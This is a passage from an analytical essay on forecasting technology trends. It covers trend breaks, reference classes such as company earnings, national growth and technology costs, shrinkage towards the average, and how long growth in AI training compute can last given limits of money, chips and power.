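Measuring jumps in years also makes them look much larger in slow trends. If a quantity grows by 1% a year, a jump to 2.7 times its level equals 100 years of progress. If it doubles every year, the same jump equals less than 18 months. AI Impacts found an average of about one clear 100-year jump per thousand years of a trend. That average is a poor guide to fast-growing trends, because a 100-year jump in a quantity that doubles every year would require an increase by a factor of about 10³⁰.

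Jumps were most common in features such as the size of a ship, which are only part of what people want from a product. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps of at least 10 years' progress, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Neither of the survey's two AI trends, chess ratings and image-recognition errors, had a jump that large.

### Calling a break too early

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has repeatedly underestimated solar power. Its outlooks from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2015. The world added 50, according to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017). Unearthed belongs to the campaign group Greenpeace, but a less partisan review of every outlook from 1993 to 2022, summarised by pv magazine, also found the solar projections far too low, although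 those of total energy demand were largely accurate.

In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey describes how this kept happening. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest data, then projected that yearly installations would stay roughly flat. Suppose installations are 10 gigawatts this year and grow by 40% a year. They will reach 54 gigawatts in five years, while the flat projection still gives 10. A year later, the agency starts from 14 gigawatts but again assumes no growth, so its new five-year projection is also too low by a factor of 5.4.

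These projections assume particular policies, so part of the error comes from policies that governments adopted later. *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* (Gabbatiss, 2022) attributes the revision partly to new policies. Later policies are a weaker excuse for an agency that erred in the same direction for so many years. A forecaster who sees this pattern in their own record should raise their forecast growth rate as well as their starting point.

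Solar deployment kept growing past the point where the IEA projected growth would stop, but more slowly than before, so Farmer and Lafond's extrapolation was too high.

### How successive S-curves make a long exponential

A technology can keep improving after each method behind it has reached its limit. Suppose that each new method has a ceiling ten times as high as the last one, and reaches half of that ceiling five years later. The score of method $k$ in year $t$ is

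$$q_k(t) = \frac{10^k}{1+e^{-(t-5k)}}.$$

| Year | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| 7.5 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 0.6 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 50 | 6.7 | 50 |
| 12.5 | 10 | 92 | 76 | 92 |
| 15 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 500 |

The best score grows tenfold every five years, a drift of 0.46, even though each method levels off. Growth slows a little as each method nears its ceiling, then speeds up when the next one takes over. A forecaster could easily dismiss method 2 in year 5, because it still looks seven times worse than method 1, much as jets once looked worse than propellers.

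The overall trend lasts as long as successors keep arriving in time. If method 3 arrived five years late, the best score would stay between 92 and 100 from year 12.5 to year 17.5. If each method has an 80% chance of getting a timely successor, the expected number of methods in the chain is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5, so the overall trend lasts about five times as long as a single method stays in the lead.

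Computers have had such a chain. According to a National Research Council report, engineers moved from mechanical relays to vacuum tubes, then to separate transistors, and then to integrated circuits with many transistors on one chip, and performance grew exponentially throughout the twentieth century. Heat had become a problem for chip designers by the early 1980s, and they solved it by adopting CMOS, a type of circuit that uses power almost only when it switches. This cut the power needed for a computation more than thirtyfold. When heat became a problem again around 2004, nobody had a comparable replacement ready.

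*Discovering a Regularity* (2019) studies 800 years of advances in small arms, far longer than any one design lasted, and considers both plain exponentials and curves whose growth rate rises over time. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) finds support for steady exponential progress when researchers track the best results across a whole field rather than those of one product. It notes that optical lithography, which uses light to print circuits on chips, once seemed to be levelling off but then kept improving.

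Long chains of successive methods are also easier to find after the fact, because historians notice the fields in which a successor arrived and seldom chart a fashionable technology that died with its first method. A series made up only of records also gains no new points while progress has stopped, so the trend can appear to hold for years after the last record.

### What causes breaks

Physical limits can often be foreseen well in advance, but each applies to a particular method. In 2007, Intel got around the limit on how thin an insulating layer could be by starting to use a new material. The air speed record likewise rose past the limit for propeller aircraft. A physical limit breaks the overall trend only if no replacement is ready, so a forecaster has to judge how ready the alternatives are as well as the physics.

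Many upward breaks happen when a new method replaces an old one, and anyone who tracks the new method separately can see such a break coming. Aeroplanes were already about as fast as ocean liners in the early 1900s and were improving faster, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When they managed this in 1919, the record speed rose about fourfold at once. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) describes a related mechanism in a mathematical model of a technology with many connected parts. If a few parts are bottlenecks, progress can stall for long periods and then jump when one of them improves.

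A lack of money can end a trend well before physical limits do. The National Academies' *Computer and Semiconductor Technology Trends and Implications* points out that chipmakers need revenue from each generation to pay for research on the next. If the cost of each step grows faster than revenue, progress has to slow eventually. The same constraint applies to AI training compute. A rising cost for each further doubling is a sign that a trend may be approaching this limit.

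Weak demand is the easiest cause to overlook, because the technology may still have room to improve. Nobody had enough reason to pay for a faster aircraft after 1976. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. A record that depends on one buyer or an unusual purpose is a poor guide to later progress in the field.

### What base rate the record supports

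The table of cases at the start of this section contains 8 breaks in about 233 years of steady trends, or 3.4% a year. At that rate, a trend has an 84% chance of lasting another five years and a 71% chance of lasting ten. The true rate for technologies in general is probably lower, because the table includes only series that broke. Adding transistor density and other long trends without a sharp break would lower the 3.4% figure. Sempere estimates the chance of a big jump at about 1% a year, and only for technologies that have ever had one.

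Five of the eight breaks were for the worse and three for the better, but eight cases are too few to establish which direction is more common. AI Impacts' survey can't establish it either, because AI Impacts searched for upward jumps and did not count slowdowns systematically.

There are too few cases to give a precise base rate for trends that have recently sped up. The fast period lasted nine years for air speed and about five for DNA sequencing, which gives 2 breaks in 14 years, or 14% a year. But AI Impacts also found that the maximum intensity of artificial light went from growing by about 0.5% a year to an average of 90% a year, and kept up that average for 65 years. Including this case lowers the rate to 2.5%. For an established technology trend, 1% to 4% a year is a reasonable starting point, which a forecaster should adjust for what they know about physical limits, money, demand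 and possible replacements.

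## Deciding which past cases AI trends resemble

If AI trends behave like company earnings, unusually fast growth should disappear almost at once, but if they behave like technology costs, a forecaster can extend them for a decade, with error bars based on past forecasts. The same AI data can support either forecast, so choosing a reference class needs as much care as fitting the line.

### Why both records can be right

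The studies of earnings and of technology costs asked different questions about different kinds of thing.

| | Company earnings | Technology costs |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Earnings per share | Cost of one unit |
| Question | Does a firm keep outgrowing other firms? | Does a technology keep its own rate? |
| Unit | One firm | Usually a whole industry |
| Cases | Nearly all listed US firms that survived | Published records, mostly of technologies that improved |
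| What slows growth | Rivals, who respond to success | Physical limits, rising costs, weak demand |

The same data can produce both results. Suppose ten AI labs' capability scores all have a drift of 0.70 a year, and each lab's yearly change varies around this independently, with a volatility of 0.16. No lab has a lasting advantage, so each improves by more than the median five years in a row only about 3% of the time, as with firms' earnings. But their average has the same drift with a volatility of only 0.05 (0.16 / √10), because the labs' good and bad years largely cancel out. A forecaster could therefore extend the average with some confidence without being able to predict which lab will be ahead.

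The way the studies chose their samples also exaggerates the contrast. Chan and colleagues kept struggling firms in their sample for as long as those firms survived, while Farmer and Lafond dropped technologies that had not clearly improved. A sample of only the companies whose earnings had clearly grown over their full records would make earnings growth look more persistent than it is.

### Fast-growing countries

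National income is a useful third class of past cases. A country's economy combines many firms, as a technology's cost record usually does, and its growth rate is meaningful without comparison to rivals. Yet national growth rates persist poorly, so reversion to the mean isn't limited to contests between competitors.

Pritchett and Summers measured growth in income per person in up to 142 countries and compared each country's growth in different decades. The averages below come from their figures.

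| Decades compared | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | 0.33 | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| One decade in between | 0.19 | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Two decades in between | 0.07 | −0.02 to 0.15 |

A correlation of 0.33 means that growth in one decade explains about 11% of the variation in growth in the next. From 1980 to 2011, countries growing faster than average kept about 44% of their lead over the following decade, while slow-growing countries kept only 7% of their shortfall.

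Pritchett and Summers also listed 28 episodes in which a country grew by more than 6% a year. The median episode lasted nine years. Of the 21 that had ended by 2010, 19 ended in slower growth, and median growth in the next period was 2.1% a year, about the world average. A few lasted far longer. Taiwan's lasted 32 years, and China's had lasted 33 years, with growth still above 6%, when the data ended. The dating method could not detect episodes shorter than eight years, so the true median may be lower. It also ended an episode only when growth changed sharply, so we can't tell from the list how often fast growth fades gradually.

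They did not attribute these slowdowns to a single cause. Their reason for expecting a slowdown was "Mainly, because that is what rapid growth does." This is a reasonable default when nobody can say which cause will act first, but it doesn't help us judge whether a new case is different.

Official forecasters expected differences in countries' growth rates to persist more than they had in the past. In the International Monetary Fund's 2013 forecasts, countries kept 48% of their past difference from average growth, compared with 26% in earlier data over similar periods. China's income per person grew by 9.7% a year from 2000 to 2010, and Pritchett and Summers's regression predicted growth of 5.0% a year from 2013 to 2023. According to China's official statistics, the actual figure was a little under 6%, much closer to the regression's prediction than to the old trend.

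Extrapolation works well for some countries, but only cases far from the average can show whether it is better than predicting a return to the average. Pritchett and Summers extended Denmark's growth rate from before and during the First World War for 94 years and got an income per person of $23,212 for 2010. The actual figure was $23,513. Denmark had been growing by 1.9% a year, close to the world average, so predicting a return to the average gave nearly the same answer.

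### How far to move a forecast towards the average

*Shrinkage* means moving an estimated growth rate part of the way towards the average of its reference class, and a simple formula gives the distance. If a forecaster measures a drift of $\hat\mu$ over $m$ years and the volatility is $K$, luck contributes $K^2/m$ to the variance of that estimate, as in Farmer and Lafond's error formula.

The true drifts in the class also differ from one another. If their variance is $V$, the measured drifts have a variance of $V + K^2/m$, and only $V$ reflects real differences. The best straight-line forecast therefore keeps that share of the measured difference from the class average $\bar\mu$:

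$$\text{forecast drift} = \bar\mu + w(\hat\mu - \bar\mu), \qquad w = \frac{V}{V + K^2/m}.$$

In the earlier example of a hundred series with the same true drift of 0.50, $V$ is zero, so $w$ is zero and the forecast for the steepest series is 0.50. If the true drifts instead have a standard deviation of 0.10, $V$ is 0.01. With a volatility of 0.16 and five years of data, $K^2/m$ is 0.0051 and $w$ is 0.66. The forecast for a series measured at 0.68 is then 0.50 + 0.66 × 0.18 = 0.62.

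If the true drifts stay constant, the weight $w$ is also the expected correlation between growth in two separate periods of $m$ years. It serves the same purpose as the 0.6 in Kahneman and Tversky's example of the editor, but a forecaster can estimate it from data.

For company earnings, $V$ is close to zero. The spread of firms' one-year growth rates implies a volatility of about 0.28. Even if firms' true growth rates had a standard deviation of three percentage points, five years of data would give a weight of only 0.05, and the runs test showed no sign of a larger spread. Past growth also predicted little in Chan and colleagues' regressions. After controlling for a few other facts about each firm, an extra percentage point of yearly sales growth over the past five years went with 0.11 points of extra sales growth over the next five, and only 0.03 points of extra earnings growth.

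National growth doesn't fit the formula's assumption that the true drift is constant. If it were constant, the correlation between decades would not depend on the gap between them, but it falls from 0.33 to 0.07 as the gap widens. With constant drift, the correlation would also rise from 0.33 for adjacent decades to 0.49 for adjacent 20-year periods, because averaging over twice as many years halves the variance due to luck. Pritchett and Summers's figures for 20-year periods average only 0.35.

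A forecaster can allow for changing drift by multiplying $w$ by $\rho$, the correlation between the true drift during the measured period and during the forecast period. If $w$ is 0.55 and $\rho$ is 0.6 for each decade, the predicted correlations are 0.33, 0.20 and 0.12, which roughly match the table. This would mean that luck explains a bit less than half of the differences between countries' growth rates over a decade, and that a country loses about 40% of its real advantage by the next decade. An earlier version of the paper, *Asiaphoria Meet Regression to the Mean*, reports that growth in most developing countries varied more over time than between countries.

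For technologies, Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved with longer records, which suggests that $\rho$ is much closer to 1. Of the three classes, firms have hardly any lasting differences in earnings growth, countries have real differences that fade, and technologies have large differences that mostly last.

### How the weight changes with the class

Farmer and Lafond's list of 66 technologies, which includes the 13 they dropped, gives enough detail to calculate the weight. The measured drifts have a variance of 0.0210. Luck accounts for about 0.0016 of this, which leaves a $V$ of 0.0194. The average value of $K^2$ is 0.0234, so with five years of data

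$$w = \frac{0.0194}{0.0194 + 0.0234/5} = 0.8.$$

The next table repeats the calculation twice, first without the five computer hardware and genomics technologies, then with only those five. The last column applies each result to a series that has doubled every 7 months for five years (a drift of 1.19). METR measured this pace for time horizons from 2019 to 2025.

| Class | Average improvement rate | $V$ | Average $K^2$ | Weight, 5 years of data | Weight, 20 years of data | Forecast doubling time |
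|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 66 technologies | 0.09 | 0.0194 | 0.0234 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 9 months |
| 61 without hardware and genomics | 0.05 | 0.0011 | 0.0077 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 16 months |
| 5 in hardware and genomics | 0.55 | 0.018 | 0.22 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 11 months |

Removing five technologies out of 66 halves the weight and almost doubles the forecast doubling time. Most of the variation in the full list is between those five and the other 61. Removing nuclear electricity, whose cost rose quickly, from the 61 lowers the weight further, from 0.4 to 0.3. Keeping only the technologies that passed Farmer and Lafond's test for improvement has a similar effect, because dropping the worst performers narrows the spread.

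The low weight in the bottom row comes instead from DNA sequencing, whose volatility of 0.83 raises the average $K^2$ for the whole group. A forecaster should use the series' own volatility where enough data exist. With the 0.24 that Farmer and Lafond found for transistors, the weight in the bottom row rises to 0.6 and the forecast doubling time falls to about 9 months.

### AI compared with the fastest technologies

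On some measures, AI has grown faster than every technology in Farmer and Lafond's list. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, cites data showing the leading AI companies' revenue growing by a factor of about 4.1 a year, which is a drift of 1.41.

| Series | Size of drift, per year | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 1.41 | 6 months |
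| METR time horizon, 2019–2025 | 1.19 | 7 months |
| DNA sequencing cost | 0.84 | 10 months |
| Hard disk drive cost | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Transistor cost | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Perplexity of OpenAI's base models, since February 2026 | 0.156 | 4.4 years |
| Median of the 66 technologies | 0.06 | 12 years |
| Perplexity of OpenAI's base models, 2022 to February 2026 | 0.022 | 32 years |

The perplexity rows show how much this comparison depends on the measure. Each row's drift is the yearly fall in pretraining loss. Measured by perplexity, OpenAI's base models improved until early 2026 at about the same rate as the cost of milk fell. Their recent pace is faster, but still far below that of transistors. The claim that AI improves faster than other technologies therefore applies only to particular measures, such as time horizon.

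For time horizon, the gap between AI's drift and the average technology's is 1.1, far too large to be luck. Even with a high volatility of 0.50, five years of data would typically put the measured drift within about 0.22 of the true one. The shrinkage formula also stops making sense this far from the average. In the class of 61 technologies, the true drifts have a standard deviation of 0.033, which puts METR's trend about 35 standard deviations above the average. A random draw from that class would never land there, so the 16-month forecast in the table relies on a class AI does not belong to. Even in the full list, the trend is eight standard deviations above the average.

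Ruling out luck doesn't show that the growth will last, because the true drift can change, as it did in fast-growing countries. The technology sample contains very little evidence on whether such fast growth lasts, because only one of the 66 technologies, DNA sequencing, halved in cost in less than a year on average. Its fast period ended after about five years.

### Which class fits which AI trend

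One lab's lead over the others is the AI trend most like company earnings. It measures one organisation relative to others, and competitors can hire the same researchers, buy the same chips and copy published methods. A forecaster who sees one lab improving faster than its rivals should expect most of that advantage to disappear. The main argument against this is that an AI that speeds up research might help its own developer most, and so widen its lead. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* treats the automation of AI research as a possible reason for progress to accelerate. If the gains stay inside the lab that makes them, lasting differences between labs could become much larger than those between ordinary firms.

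*Progress at the frontier*, meaning the best performance any lab has achieved, looks more like a technology. The frontier doesn't fall back when rivals copy an advance, and the next lab can build on that advance. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* accepts that benchmark trends sometimes break, but considers it reasonable to extend METR's trend line for at least the next few years. Its best guess is that extrapolation has a better track record than intuition alone.

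The comparison with technology has weaknesses, though. Most records in Farmer and Lafond's sample track the cost of roughly the same product, while AI measures change as new tasks replace those that are no longer useful. The AI frontier also depends on a few labs. In the invented example, averaging over three labs instead of ten would raise the volatility from 0.05 to 0.09, because one lab's bad year would matter more. AI developers have also relied on fast-growing investment. In that respect, the frontier resembles a country in a boom, whose growth slows if investment can't keep rising, even while its firms keep learning.

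*Revenue* has an obvious counterpart in company sales, which persist better than profits do. But a factor of 4.1 a year is growth of 310%, while the 98th percentile of sales growth over five years among Chan and colleagues' surviving firms was 40.5% a year. Their figures are per share, which lowers them somewhat for firms that issue new shares, but not by enough to explain the gap. There is no useful base rate for firms growing as fast as the AI leaders.

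Revenue growth also has a foreseeable limit. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extrapolates revenue from about $20 billion a year to $100 trillion, most of the world economy's output, around the end of 2031. It gives this method some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work, but notes that earlier fast-growing technology sectors all levelled off and that revenue trends change often. A forecaster can expect the leading companies' sales to keep growing faster than most firms' without expecting them to keep quadrupling.

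### Choosing a class to get the answer one wants

An AI trend belongs to many classes, including software, computing technologies, general-purpose inventions and investment booms, and each gives a different base rate. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of it affect all the main interpretations of probability, not only the one that defines probability as a frequency in a group of cases. A forecaster therefore can't avoid it just by calling a probability a personal judgement.

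People can choose the reference class that supports what they already believe. Someone who expects AI progress to slow can cite fast-growing countries, and someone who expects no slowdown can cite transistors. The discussion around Eliezer Yudkowsky's forum post *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* includes this criticism of using past cases to argue about future technology. It also includes the opposite warning, that people who reject a base rate usually call their own case exceptional, as investors did during the dot-com boom. Both mistakes are easy to make with AI.

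One way to choose between reference classes is to test them on past forecasts. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021) did this for 21,808 US firms in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*. For each firm, they collected earlier firms with a similar value of one characteristic, such as profit margin, and used those firms' later sales growth as the forecast. If a class is sound, actual growth should fall below the class's 10th percentile 10% of the time, below its median half the time, and so on.

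Reference classes made up of firms in the same industry, the most natural choice, gave the worst forecasts at one, three and five years. The best classes grouped firms by how their profit margins had changed over several past years. For one-year forecasts, the best of these was off by an average of 0.17 percentage points across the nine percentiles checked.

This test can expose a bad class, but a class can pass it without being informative. A single class containing every firm could pass if growth rates stayed similar over time, yet it would give Amazon the same forecast as an electricity company. Theising and colleagues compared their forecast for Amazon's 2019 sales with those of 43 analysts, who expected growth of 14% to 23%. The analysts' forecasts fell between the 77th and 88th percentiles of Amazon's class, which Theising and colleagues took as a reason for the analysts to check their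 arguments. Amazon's sales then grew by about 20%. One success is weak evidence, but it shows that a forecaster with good information about a case may be right to stay far from the class average.

AI forecasters can't test their reference classes on thousands of similar cases, but they can reject classes that are inconsistent with the trend's own record. METR's trend, for example, is inconsistent with the class that excludes hardware and genomics. The choice of class also matters less as data accumulate. With five years of data, the extrapolation gets a weight of 0.8 using the full list of technologies and 0.4 using the list without hardware and genomics. With 20 years, the weights are 0.9 and 0.7.

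*Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) recommends replacing the term "outside view" with more exact ones, because people now use it for many different things. Extrapolating a long trend, taking a base rate from dozens of cases, and comparing AI with one famous invention deserve different amounts of trust. An analogy with a single case gives no estimate of $V$, so nobody can calculate how far to shrink towards that case.

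A forecaster can also treat the sources of a trend separately, as with transistors and pipelining in processor speed, and choose a class of past cases for each. AI capability grows partly because developers use more training compute and partly because they use it more efficiently. Growth in compute depends heavily on spending, so investment booms are a natural comparison. Growth in efficiency is closer to an ordinary performance curve.

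## How long growth in training compute can last

Training compute costs money, so a forecaster can estimate roughly when a given rate of growth will become unaffordable, which isn't possible for a benchmark score. Training compute also has a longer record than most AI measures, and its growth rate has clearly changed twice, rising around 2012 and falling around 2018.

### Two breaks in sixty years

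OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in large training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. It doubled every 3.4 months. After adding systems going back to 1959, OpenAI found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012. Epoch AI measured later growth from a larger database in 2024, and its *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the latest rate.

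| Period | Models | Growth per year | Doubling time | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–2012 | Well-known systems (OpenAI) | 1.4 times | 2 years | 0.35 |
| 2012–2018 | Largest well-known systems (OpenAI) | 11.5 times | 3.4 months | 2.45 |
| 2018–2024 | Ten largest at any time (Epoch AI) | 4.2 times | 5.8 months | 1.44 |
| 2020–2026 | Five largest language models at any time (Epoch AI) | 5 times | 5.2 months | 1.61 |

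The last two rates cover different groups of models, and their 90% intervals overlap (3.6 to 4.9 and 4 to 6), so they don't show that growth has picked up again.

Before 2012, researchers seldom trained AI on graphics chips (GPUs). Most of the large runs of 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and those of the next two years used 10 to 100. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that developers could scale up quickly at first because their experiments were tiny compared with the computing power already available, and that growth slowed once runs passed about 10²² operations and needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build.

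Epoch AI's 80% interval for the date of the slowdown runs from October 2016 to August 2019. So the trend was ending at about the time OpenAI published it, and nobody could have confirmed this from the data available then.

Part of the apparent break comes from the choice of models. OpenAI's 300,000-fold figure ends with AlphaGo Zero, which Epoch AI treats as an outlier because most of its compute was used to simulate games. Epoch AI found that compute for the ten largest models at any time grew 6.9 times a year from 2010 to June 2020, well below OpenAI's 11.5 times a year.

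Epoch AI also checked how well a steady growth rate would have predicted the compute used by later models. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations in May 2020. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from there gives 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ by December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra, which used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵. But Gemini Ultra was in the data used to estimate that growth rate, so this isn't a true hindcast. Using only the data available in June 2020, estimates of the rate could have ranged from 3.2 times a year (for all notable models) to 6.9, which gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 2.6 × 10²⁶. OpenAI's 2018 rate would have given 1.7 × 10²⁷, about 35 times the estimate for Gemini Ultra.

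The 2026 figure is less certain than the earlier ones because companies have published little about their largest models since early 2025. The largest run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Some leading models use much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶, though a reply points out that its very largest models may be exceptions. Many of this year's leading models have therefore used at most five times as much compute as GPT-4, which used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023, while three years of growth at 5 times a year would multiply compute by 125.

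### The 2018 trend extended to today

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, extended OpenAI's trend and estimated its cost. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Google's cloud service charged about $450 for that much compute, even if the chips ran at full speed throughout. The last row of the table continues their calculation to December 2026.

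| Date | Cost of a model on the 2018 trend | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | $9.4 million | GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million |
| End of 2021 | $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's US economy |
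| June 2026 | Over $25 trillion | US gross domestic product (GDP) |
| December 2026 | $92 trillion | Most of the world's yearly output |

The December 2026 model would need 1.8 × 10³¹ operations, about 35,000 times as many as Grok 4.

Cheaper computing would hardly have extended the trend. Lohn and Musser found that if the compute available per dollar doubled every four years, the cost would pass US GDP in November 2026 instead of June 2026. If it doubled every two years, the date would move to May 2027. The trend required compute to double 3.5 times a year, and even the faster price decline would provide only half a doubling a year.

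They also calculated that, by December 2025, training one model on the trend would occupy every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. Even if there were ten times as many chips as they estimated, that point would come only a year later.

Large errors matter so little because the time left depends on a logarithm:

$$\text{years left} = \frac{\ln(\text{ceiling}/\text{current cost})}{\ln(\text{yearly growth factor of cost})}.$$

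With a doubling every 3.4 months, a spending ceiling ten times as high lets growth continue for only 11 more months. This is the main reason compute growth is easier to bound than capability growth. A forecaster knows the current cost, can measure its growth and can name a sum that nobody could spend. For a time horizon or a capability index, nobody knows whether there is a ceiling or how far away it is.

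By the same formula, a limit that looks distant can be only a few years away. In 2018, OpenAI thought the largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, "so absolute limits remain far away". Going from $5 million to $1 trillion is a factor of 200,000, or 17.6 doublings, which takes five years at 3.4 months each. OpenAI recognised that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought the trend could last several more years. Within months, Carey (2018) questioned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long such fast growth could continue.

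An upper bound gives the latest date a trend could break, but the break can come much earlier. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years at most, and suspected that it already had. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied. They were right about the break, but they also expected progress to rely much less on massive increases in compute, and Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much as GPT-3. The budget has so far sustained growth of 5 times a year, though it could not sustain the earlier rate of 11.5.

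### What the growth consists of

Training compute is the product of three things:

$$\text{compute} = \text{hourly spending} \times \text{operations per dollar} \times \text{hours of training}.$$

According to Epoch AI's current figures, the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Multiplying them gives 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2, close to the measured growth in training compute of 5 times a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Spending per hour of training must therefore have grown by a factor of about 3.5 / 1.4 = 2.5 a year.

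| Component | Growth per year | Share of total growth, on a log scale | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly spending | 2.5 times | Just over half | Budgets and supply |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49 times | About a quarter | Chip technology |
| Length of run | 1.4 times | About a fifth | Better chips and methods arriving during the run |

These shares are rough because the components come from different samples and periods. Epoch AI attributed about a third of the growth for models since 2018 to longer training runs. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1), which is slower than the current rate of 3.5.

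*Length of run* will probably stop contributing first. A developer who starts early gets more training time but has to use older chips and methods. Suppose that the release date is fixed, the run lasts $T$ years, and chips and methods together improve with a drift of $g$. The useful work done is then proportional to

$$T e^{-gT},$$

which is greatest when $T = 1/g$. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much for the same money. That makes $g$ equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A 12-month run would do about 6% less useful work, despite more than three extra months of computing.

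On the current trend, training runs will reach this limit around May 2027, although Epoch AI's 90% interval is August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing replaces the growth from longer runs, compute will then grow 5 / 1.4 = 3.6 times a year. Developers could replace it by using more chips, which would increase spending. Faster algorithmic progress would lower the limit. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the best run would last less than five months.

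*Performance per dollar* can probably keep improving for longest, but not smoothly. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate new spending. Lohn and Musser described an earlier flat period, when Nvidia's main 2020 chip gave only 5% more standard operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. Much of the improvement in that period came from less precise arithmetic, which eventually makes the trained model worse if taken too far. They report that compute per dollar has doubled about every 2.3 years since the 1940s. If spending and run length stopped growing, training compute would double about every two years, as it did before 2012.

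### Money, chips and power

Spending is therefore the most important component, and it is still rising fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is roughly tripling each year.

So far, these companies have increased their compute faster than the supply of chips has grown by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its example, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year and passes 80% within about five years. Soon after that, their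 compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

That supply would have to grow much faster for the leading companies' compute to keep quadrupling every year. If chips improve by 1.49 times a year, capital spending on AI would have to grow 2.7 times a year (4 / 1.49). The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, or 1.7 times. The table starts from Epoch AI's rough figure of $1 trillion in 2027.

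| Year | Capital spending needed for compute to quadruple yearly | Capital spending with 70% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.7 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| 2029 | $7.2 trillion | $2.9 trillion |
| 2030 | $19 trillion | $4.9 trillion |
| 2031 | $52 trillion | $8.4 trillion |

One trillion dollars is already about 3% of US GDP and almost 1% of world output, and capital spending takes up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. If the world could spend at most $10 trillion a year on AI hardware and buildings, the first path would reach that limit in 2029 and the second in 2031. Doubling the limit would delay these dates by about 8 and 16 months, respectively.

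The best argument against a ceiling this low is that revenue has also grown fast. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If AI greatly accelerated economic growth, the ceiling would rise with the economy. Epoch AI thinks continued quadrupling would require that acceleration, and sees no guarantee that capital spending will keep rising rapidly after 2026.

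Supply shortages may slow the growth of training compute before a lack of money does. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, a sign that demand was growing faster than supply. Chipmakers also need advanced packaging and fast memory for each processor, and data-centre operators need electricity and a grid connection. The scarcest of these determines how much new computing power comes into use.

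Power use gives another rough bound. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data-centre capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If capacity reaches 12 gigawatts by the end of that year and then triples annually, OpenAI will need 324 gigawatts by the end of 2030. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, that is enough power for about 250 million average American homes, far more than the country has.

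Near-term growth is also easier to forecast because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so forecasters can already count most of the large sites that will be working in 2028. The largest known site today has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta expects one of its own to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, the capacity of the largest site would grow a little over 2 times a year. Training runs can grow faster than this only if developers spread them over several sites or use more of each site for longer.

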